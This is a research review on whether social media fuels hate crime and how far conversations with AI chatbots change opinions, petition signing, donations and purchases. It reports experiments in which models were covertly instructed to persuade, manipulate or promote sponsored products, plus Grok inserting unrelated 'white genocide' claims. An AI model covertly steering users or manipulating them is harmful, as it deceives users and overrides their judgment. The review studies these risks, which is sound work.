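Some evidence comes from Russia, where Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used an accident of VKontakte's early history at a Saint Petersburg university to study the network's effect on ethnic hate crime. More VKontakte users led to more hate crimes in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, as one would expect if the network helped attackers find accomplices. In a national survey experiment, they also found evidence that social media had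 persuaded people to hold more xenophobic views. Both mechanisms could therefore be at work, and views could change widely while violence remained confined to places with enough willing attackers.

The larger effect on group crimes is also consistent with the second mechanism. People who learn that their neighbours share their hatred may feel safer acting on it together, even if they have known one another for years. The study uses the same accident as the work on protests, so a flaw in that instrument would affect both.

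### Germany's law against hateful posts

If hateful posts lead to attacks, removing the posts should reduce attacks. Germany tried this on a large scale with the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). From January 2018, social media companies with more than two million users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first checked whether the law had changed what people posted. They used a Google tool that scores a text roughly by the share of people who would find it offensive. The study's first version (Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller, 2022) gives "Refugees are trash" as an example of a tweet that scores 0.8. After the law took effect, the scores of tweets about refugees fell by 19 percent among users whose earlier tweets had been the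 most offensive, and by about 5 percent among AfD followers. Some of this fall is due to the removal of the worst posts, because the data include only tweets that survived.

Anti-refugee crimes fell too, and they fell more in places where more people followed the AfD on Facebook. Each additional standard deviation of followers was associated with about 1 percent fewer incidents. Attacks had already dropped a long way from their peak in early 2016, so they might have fallen furthest anyway in the places that had seen the most. But before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in municipalities with many and few AfD followers, and the first version of the study found no comparable fall in theft or drug crime. I think this is better evidence than the outages because it covers thousands of incidents and a change that lasted for years.

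The effect is small, however. One percent of the roughly 2,000 anti-refugee incidents recorded each year is about 20. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate a much larger reduction, about 250 hate crimes a year, by comparing Germany with an average of 21 other countries, weighted to match Germany's earlier record. Their figure covers hate crimes against all groups, and it includes any effect that was the same in every town, which the comparison between municipalities would miss. It also assumes that this average shows what would have happened in Germany without the law, and countries differ greatly in how they record hate crime.

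The study's evidence on how the law worked supports Cowen's suspicion that people used Facebook to organise. The researchers read the descriptions of 10,080 incidents and recorded how many people took part in each. The law's effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. In a long-running German survey, attitudes towards refugees did not improve among active social media users compared with non-users, or among AfD supporters.

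The survey makes a broad change in attitudes an unlikely explanation. But a survey like this includes few if any people who would burn down a refugee home, so it can't rule out that the law kept some of them from becoming more extreme. Coordination less easily explains the result for lone attackers, although some may have had online help that was never in a police report.

If social media causes violence, how it does so affects which remedies would work. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest using language models to soften hateful posts, which would distort online discussion less than deleting them. This might help if offensive language itself encourages violence, but it would do little about a politely worded post that tells people where a new refugee home is and when to meet there.

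### Radio in Rwanda

The best-known estimate of how much the media can contribute to violence comes from a much more extreme case, the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, when the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages that could not, largely because hills blocked the signal. The broadcasts increased killing by both militias and ordinary civilians. The paper estimates that about 51,000 perpetrators took part because of the station, accounting for roughly 10 percent of the violence.

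The broadcasts also increased militia violence in nearby villages that could not receive them, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Armed groups may have recruited in those villages or travelled to them. A study that compared only listeners with non-listeners would have missed the indirect effect. In the simple product for extra acts, s was greater than 1 for militia violence.

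Danning objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that Yanagizawa-Drott measured whether people could receive the station rather than whether they listened to it. Researchers need to know in detail how Rwandans used radio to judge how closely reception matches listening. Danning also makes this argument in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*. FIRE is an American group that campaigns for free speech, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

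The objection is reasonable but does not by itself explain the result. If reception were only loosely related to listening, the estimated effect of reception should be too small. The estimate would be too large only if reception were correlated with something else that increased killing, such as roads that militias could use.

Another doubt is whether the estimate applies outside a genocide. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* contrasts an early version of it with political scientist Scott Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only because violence was already under way. Both could be right, because Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much the radio added to a genocide that was already happening, with militias at work across the country. The same broadcasts might have led to very little violence in a peaceful country. The Russian and American results fit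 this reading, since VKontakte increased hate crimes where nationalism was already strong, and Twitter use was not linked to anti-Muslim crimes until the Trump campaign.

### Unreported crimes and unpublished studies

All the research on hate crime depends on someone noticing and recording it, and social media could affect the reporting as well as the crime. In a town where many people use Facebook, a photograph of a swastika on a refugee home may reach a journalist within an hour, while in another town the owner may paint over it. The German study compares each town with itself, so permanent differences in reporting cancel out. But if people in Facebook-heavy towns pay more attention to refugees in weeks with many posts, they may also report a larger share of incidents in those weeks.

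Müller and Schwarz repeated their analysis of internet outages using only incidents reported by the police or the government, about half the total, and the result held. This addresses the possibility that outages merely kept journalists from learning about incidents. It helps less with minor crimes, since the police can't record an insult or a broken window that nobody reports. Arson and serious assault are harder to overlook, so results for these crimes are more trustworthy, but the crimes are much rarer.

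Published effects are probably larger than the real ones. A small effect on a rare crime will reach statistical significance only if chance exaggerates it, and researchers who find nothing may never publish. The choice of cases adds a similar bias. Researchers study Germany in 2016 and Rwanda in 1994 because there was so much violence, and few would think to study a country where millions read hateful posts and nobody attacked anyone. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Cowen quotes, found it suspicious that every robustness test in the German paper confirmed its result, since one normally expects some test to fail and show the limits of a finding.

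The studies are also less independent than they may appear. Müller and Schwarz worked on both German studies and the American one, and two of the researchers behind the VKontakte protest study also worked on the one about hate crime. These researchers may well be right, and they have been open about many weaknesses in their data. But when the same people measure social media use and choose comparisons in similar ways, a mistake in one study is more likely to recur in the next. A study by another team, in a country chosen before anyone knew whether such crimes had increased there, would add more to the evidence than another reanalysis of the same incidents.

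## How conversations with AI change opinions, petition signing and donations

In 2025 and 2026, several teams randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot and then asked them to sign a petition or donate part of their pay. These experiments show cause and effect far more clearly than the outage studies of hate crime, but only for acts that take very little effort or money.

### How far opinions move

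Two large studies from December 2025 measured effects on political opinions. In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and others reported on about 77,000 people who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations typically shifted opinions by around 10 percentage points. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. In the overt part of Velez and colleagues' experiment, one conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

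Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5 points.

The *Science* and *Nature* teams both concluded that chatbots persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Of the strategies the *Science* team tested, telling models to supply information worked best, moving opinions 2.26 points more than simply telling them to persuade. But Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no gain on average. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. Telling a model to supply information therefore doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

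### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the role of factual claims. The study looked for people who could persuade as well as AI. It paid participants to rate their agreement with one of ten British policies, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

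| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. It may have helped a little, but the improvement on their earlier performance was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in every group except the canvassers, and no one's estimate was higher than the AI's.

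The AI's lead came from how much it could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much opinions changed.

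The limit also made the messages shorter and slower, so this doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the word count did, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

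### Signing a real petition

In a separate project, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments, they collected 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026, from a total of 14,779 British adults. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked with an AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

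Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on its website, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and pressed the button to sign. The experiments also measured other ways of helping the organisation.

| Outcome | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
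| Directing charity money to the organisation and not to an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of the participant's own bonus given to the organisation | +4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised 3p each for the organisation (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

In the 2025 column, the effects shrink as the acts demand more of participants. Signing took about a minute, and directing charity money cost participants nothing. Giving up part of a bonus cost them money, and the conversation raised the average gift by only 8 pence. Clicking took effort, and the effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. However, the conversations were aimed at getting signatures, which may partly explain the smaller effects on gifts and clicks.

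The effect on signing was larger in the second experiment, in 2026, but that experiment used different strategies and some different petitions as well as different models. The increase therefore does not show that newer models are better at getting signatures. Supplying information about the issue, a strategy used in both experiments, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second, so the new strategies can explain only part of the increase.

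All eight strategies tested in the 2026 experiment increased petition signing. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from describing all the strategies to the model and letting it choose among them during the conversation. Asking people to make a concrete plan raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Four other strategies, including appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they did nothing, raised it by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. The information strategy had the smallest effect.

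Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations on average in 2026, which seems too little to explain the signatures. In the threshold model, where people act once their net inclination is above zero, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations adds at most 6 percentage points to the share who act. The 19.7-point gain in signing would require a shift of at least 0.5. The survey scale may miss some of the change in opinion, but most of the effect on signing probably came from something other than changed opinions, such as repeated encouragement or a stronger sense that a signature would help.

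The control group had not discussed the petition before the researchers asked them to sign. The 19.7-point gain therefore combines the effect of hearing about the cause with the effect of any skill the AI had in presenting it. A leaflet or a short film might have produced much of it.

### Do the most persuasive conversations get the most signatures?

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the kinds of AI persuasion that change opinions most also lead the most people to sign petitions. Across the 15 conditions of the 2025 experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight strategies tested in 2026, the correlation was 0.18. How much people felt they had learned was strongly correlated with the effect on opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signing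 (−0.15 and −0.16). The researchers conclude that experiments that measure only opinions may mislead people about which kinds of AI persuasion lead to action.

Both correlation estimates are imprecise because the first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second only eight. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from about −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The results are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong positive one.

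A correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing may also have been hard to find because the conditions barely differed in their real effects on signing. In 2025, prompts to supply information about the issue raised signing by about 12 percentage points, and randomly chosen prompts raised it by about 13. Each condition had only about 430 participants, so chance alone would shift its signing rate by around 2 points.

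This is less of a problem in the 2026 experiment, where the strategies differed by more than chance would explain. The test statistic was 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in signing between strategies was real. The rest, which is noise, would weaken a true correlation by only about a sixth. The main difficulty is that eight strategies are too few to estimate the correlation well.

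A correlation across conditions also doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds are the ones who acted. Suppose one prompt changes the minds of 20 people in a hundred, and all 20 sign a petition. Another prompt changes 10 minds in a hundred, and those 10 sign, but it also gets signatures from 10 people who already agreed. Both prompts produce 20 signatures, so the effect on opinion does not predict the effect on signing, even though everyone whose mind changed signed.

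Two other results give better reasons to treat opinions and actions separately. In the 2026 study, the information strategy was among the best at raising support for the petitions and the worst at getting signatures, a comparison Hackenburg and colleagues had registered in advance. This shows that the best way to change opinions need not be the best way to get people to act, although the information strategy still raised signing by 16.2 points.

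Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. The threshold model predicts this, since supporters are already closer to acting. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions seemed not to move because they had already given the highest answer on the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a campaign that wants signatures should talk to its supporters, and experiments that exclude supporters or measure only changes of opinion will miss most of the effect.

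Whether people have the conversation affects petition signing more than which strategy the AI uses. The weakest strategy increased signing by more than two-thirds as much as the strongest, whereas the effects on opinion ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

### Raising money

Another experiment compared human persuaders with AI at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

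Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (95 percent interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's 14.7 pence lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the claim that the AI was "more than 3x" as effective is less certain because the canvassers' effect is imprecisely estimated. The AI raised the share of people who gave by 6 percentage points and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence.

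The conditions of the donation experiment favored the AI. Experienced fundraisers may rely on their voice, appearance and sense of when to stop talking, none of which helps much in a text chat with a stranger. They also had to type every message, because the researchers blocked copying and pasting. In the contest over opinions, the AI's lead depended on its speed. The researchers did not test a slower AI in the donation experiment, so the reason for its lead there is unknown.

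AI seems to have much less of an advantage over people in short written appeals, where its speed helps less and it can't write more than a person can. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans social media posts of up to 280 characters on behalf of cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and others by people. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The AI's posts drew only slightly larger donations in both experiments, even though the human writers weren't professionals. They were students and researchers trained in behavioural science in one experiment and members of the public in the other.

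### Weaker effects and null results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments that measured both beliefs and actions among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health. Two versions of the model had the same goal, but only one was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards that argued for the same side as the AI. The table shows the share of each group that agreed to each action, calculated from the counts in the appendix.

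| Act | Cards | AI without instructions to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition on the policy | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Invest a bonus in the chosen fund | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| See a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Pay for a trial of a food supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| See a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

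Only the effects on signing and investing were statistically significant. Signing rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, far less than the 19.7 points in the British petition experiment. Much of the difference is probably due to the comparison groups. The British comparison group received no persuasion, whereas DeepMind's read one-sided cards, so DeepMind measured only how much more a conversation increased signing than written persuasion did.

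The petitions also differed. DeepMind's participants said whether they wanted to sign anonymously, and they did not know that the organisations behind the petitions and donations were invented. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so the result partly measures how ready people were to act on what they believed after the conversation, even if the AI had not convinced them.

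People's beliefs changed more than their behaviour. Among people who initially opposed the side the treatment favoured, 31 percent of those who read the policy cards changed sides, compared with about 49 percent of those who talked with the manipulative AI. In the health experiments, the manipulative AI changed more people's preferences between two supplements than the cards did (55 percent versus 46 percent), but it had no detectable effect on whether they paid for a trial or asked to see an adviser.

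In the policy experiments, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative technique from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but its effects on what people did were similar to those of the model without these instructions. The model tended to be less successful when it appealed to fear or guilt. This could be because it tried such appeals on people who were already resisting, so the association doesn't show that fear and guilt put people off. But it also doesn't support the idea that an AI needs crude manipulation to influence behaviour.

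An experiment before a real election found no clear effect on voting. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave 1,463 Californians either the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from that guide, to help them learn about a proposition on the November 2024 ballot. Chatbot users answered 13.7 percentage points more of the difficult questions correctly, but a week later, without access to the chatbot or the guide, the two groups did equally well.

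Reported turnout in the presidential election was 2.3 points lower among people assigned to the chatbot than in the comparison group. The standard error was 1.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 1. Nearly 93 percent of the comparison group said they had voted, which left little room for an increase. The estimates for how people voted are even less precise. Votes in favour of the proposition on crime were an estimated 9 points higher among people assigned to the chatbot, with a standard error of 6.3.

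Ash and colleagues also lost more than a third of their participants before the final survey, and they relied on self-reported turnout. More importantly, the chatbot was meant to inform voters, not persuade them. The experiment suggests that making political information easier to get has no large effect on turnout, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an AI that tries to get people to vote or stay home.

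### What remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their contests with human persuaders to take a follow-up survey. About seven in ten of the people who had discussed policies rated those policies again, most of them around ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

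The AI's effect therefore retained about 15 percent of its original size, with an interval of 3 to 26 percent. Effects on opinions seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 chatbot experiment on immigration, about 5 of 13 points were left after one month. If an effect kept fading at that rate, practically nothing would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the issues and models differed, but it suggests that a small part of one conversation's effect can last.

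In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the reduction was still there two months later. Evidence against a specific factual claim may persuade people for longer than arguments for a policy, because they will hear others dispute those arguments.

The effect on giving did not last. About four and a half months after the first donation, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which excludes a lead close to the original 14.7 pence.

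This fading hardly matters when someone donates or signs a petition on the spot, but a persuader who wants to change a vote might have to wait until just before the election or hold many conversations with the same person. These experiments leave unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or only restore what had faded. The follow-up was not preregistered, so its estimates deserve a little more caution than those from the original experiments.

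### Paid attention, politeness and cheap acts

All these experiments paid people to take part. Those in the petition experiments earned about £12 an hour and talked for an average of seven minutes. Outside an experiment, a person who receives an unexpected message can close it after one line. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to using AI this way.

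Payment may also make people want to help the researchers. A participant who has just spent several minutes hearing reasons to sign a petition can easily guess the study's purpose when the petition appears. People in the control group had no such hint. Some of the 19.7 points could therefore come from participants who signed because they thought the researchers expected it.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that politeness does not easily explain an effect on opinions that lasts for months. That is a fair argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points had disappeared, as an effect of politeness would. The comparison between AI and canvassers is more reassuring, because both groups of participants were asked to give to Save the Children and so had the same reason to think that the researchers wanted a donation. Politeness can explain why people gave more than the control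 group, but it does not easily explain why they gave more when the AI asked than when a canvasser did.

The acts took little effort or money, which is a bigger limit on what the results can show about voting or protest. The £1 was a bonus that participants had only just received, and people are probably freer with such money than with their wages. In their real campaigns for Save the Children, AppcoUK's canvassers raised an average of about £36.50 per donor. Getting an extra 21 pence out of a bonus doesn't show whether an AI could persuade someone to set up a monthly payment.

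An online shopping experiment shows how much AI can change people's choices when the choice costs them nothing extra. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose a free ebook from a large catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. Merely showing the sponsored books first in a chat had little effect (26.8 percent), so the increase came from the conversation rather than the placement. Adding a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning to the promotional chatbot reduced its share only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

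The chatbot did not make people value the books more. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, 30 to 39 percent of people in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After learning which books the researchers had promoted, about 5 percent more of the people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave theirs up.

But redirecting a choice may be enough for a seller. If about 35 percent of people kept the book they chose, whether or not it was sponsored, the share who ended up with a sponsored book rose from about 8 percent to 21 percent. Salvi and colleagues' participants were going to choose a book anyway, so they only had to be persuaded which one to choose. Many people will likewise vote whether or not they talk with a chatbot, but most voters care much more about who wins a presidential election than readers care about which unfamiliar free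 ebook they get.

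## How much AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In the paid experiments on petitions and donations, people assigned to a persuasive conversation had agreed to have one. Ordinary users mostly use chatbots for work, homework and writing, and seldom ask for a political argument. But a company that runs a popular chatbot could insert arguments into conversations about other topics. Something similar happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were hard to miss, but Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler attempt would change people's opinions.

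### A working chatbot with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to try a new chatbot. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 in all. The chatbot could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot. For four weeks, participants used the new one for small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

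The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction.

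All three groups chose their own topics and earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. At the end, everyone answered three questions about basic income. The 632 people in one of the groups without the instruction then each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again.

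The only planned difference between the stealth group and the others before the final survey was the hidden instruction. Comparing their opinions therefore measures the combined result of every step in ordinary use: whether the subject came up, whether the chatbot then tried to persuade, whether its argument convinced anyone, and whether the effect lasted until the survey. In the first section's notation, this is r × Δ × d, with opinions in place of acts. The overt conversation, like other survey experiments, measures almost only Δ. Both estimates come from the same pool of people, issue and questions, so the gap between them is much easier to interpret than a gap between two separate studies.

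### A small effect after two changes to the platform

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added a news story about the economy to the chatbot's daily digest, and a week later they added buttons that suggested economic topics. Both changes applied to all three groups, so the comparison remained fair, but they gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income than ordinary use would have. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

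The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, or just over two of the average person's roughly 65 conversations. If these mentions had been spread randomly, almost nine in ten people would have seen at least one. The actual share was much lower because some people often discussed money and work with the chatbot, while others hardly ever did.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One overt conversation |
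|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinions of basic income (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on support for, or opposition to, paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The evidence that the hidden arguments had any effect is weak. The researchers had registered a one-sided test, which can detect only movement in the intended direction, and it gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, which is the usual threshold. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect in any week. The evidence that any effect was small is much stronger, since even the top of the interval is about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

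The yes-or-no result leaves more room for concern. An effect of 1 percentage point among ten million users would amount to 100,000 people, and the interval runs from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. However, Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, so they would expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also measured only opinions, and the earlier experiments show that effects on opinion don't reliably predict effects on action.

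The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long either effect lasted.

### Too little exposure or weaker arguments?

The hidden persuasion had a tenth of the effect of the overt conversation, perhaps because few people encountered the argument, or because it did little to persuade those who saw it. If low exposure was the main reason, a company could get much larger effects by making its chatbot raise the subject more often.

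The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is lower than 60 percent because some mentions of basic income did not clearly argue for either side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people who received the argument because of the instruction. If everyone else had also received it and responded in the same way, the overall effect would only have doubled, and the overt conversation would still have been five times as effective. The interval for the 0.068 estimate reaches 0.136, and even that is less than half the effect of the overt conversation.

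Some of the remaining gap is due to time, because the hidden arguments could be weeks old by the time of the survey, while the overt conversation had only just ended. Among people whose conversations had an opening for the argument within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14. Taken at face value, the tenfold gap then splits into a factor of about two because the argument never reached some people, about two because its effect faded, and about two and a half because the hidden arguments were weaker. This split is rough, because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in the 24-hour group, and the interval around 0.14 runs from about 0.04 to 0.24.

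Several signs suggest that the arguments themselves were weak. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, its sentences naming the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone who had three such conversations over two months would still have read less about basic income than in one overt chat. The chatbot also argued badly against the policy, often listing its benefits before expressing doubts. Supporters of basic income were not harder to persuade than opponents, since the overt conversation moved them more (0.42 versus 0.22 standard deviations). The hidden arguments moved supporters less than opponents (0.022 versus 0.057) because the chatbot made a poor case to supporters when it had to be brief and discreet.

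The choice of models does not explain the small effect either. When the researchers tested both models in ordinary survey experiments on basic income, one conversation moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

In an earlier trial on the same platform, participants discussed social media at length with a chatbot that researchers had instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero, after about nine weeks. Participants did not know the chatbot had a side, so hiding the aim does not by itself prevent persuasion. But the researchers had to pay people to bring up the topic.

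Velez and colleagues also argue that more exposure did not increase persuasion. They used people's conversations before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. However, the experiment could have missed a real difference. If every conversation had the same small effect, the effects in the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which this experiment was too small to detect reliably.

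The data therefore support both explanations, and suggest that weak arguments and fading effects mattered more than the share of people reached. They can't show how much of the weakness came from brevity, the distraction of another topic or the chatbot's hedging. Politeness towards the researchers may also have inflated the overt effect, which would make the hidden arguments look weaker than they were.

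### Did people notice?

The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them. The differences were about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. These differences appeared even though the platform used another AI model to check whether each mention of basic income was forced, and removed the final paragraph of a reply if it contained a forced mention, before the user saw it.

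Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost because it can drive users away, but the evidence for this is thin. All four differences are only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked, and an average of all the ratings was not significantly lower in the stealth group. Trust in the chatbot did not fall. The stealth group said they were less inclined to continue, but they sent about as many messages as the others. But participants had little reason to stop using a chatbot that earned them $4 a week, so the experiment couldn't show whether ordinary customers would leave.

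The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have made them more suspicious and harder to persuade than ordinary users.

More forceful arguments would probably be easier to notice. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the stealth chatbot to bring up basic income, and generated new replies using the instruction for overt persuasion. A separate model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, rated the overt replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the original ones. This is only a prediction of users' preferences, but it is consistent with the large difference in how biased people found the two kinds of conversation.

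### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

A persuader has fewer opportunities on most political subjects than on basic income. On the experimental platform, economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, and everyday money and work came up in 4.5 percent. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 percent, immigration in 0.3 percent, and abortion in 0.04 percent.

Data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show a similar pattern. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analyses aggregated records that Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Velez and colleagues cite a later Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations from the last full week of September, about six weeks before the midterm elections.

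| Kind of conversation | Where and when | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about politics or public records | Claude, US, April–May 2026 | About 0.5% |
| About elections or voting | Claude, US, late September 2026 | 0.51% |
| Asking for a voting recommendation | Claude, US, late September 2026 | 0.01% |
| Touching on politics, policy or social issues | Claude, US, late September 2026 | 5.75% |
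| About the 2026 midterms | Experimental platform, August–September 2026 | 0.74% |

How much chatbot use counts as political depends on the definition. Conversations that touch on politics, policy or a social issue are about eleven times as common as conversations about elections. A company that wanted to push users towards one party could use the broader set of conversations, but it would have to change the chatbot's answers on many subjects, which would give outside auditors more chances to catch it.

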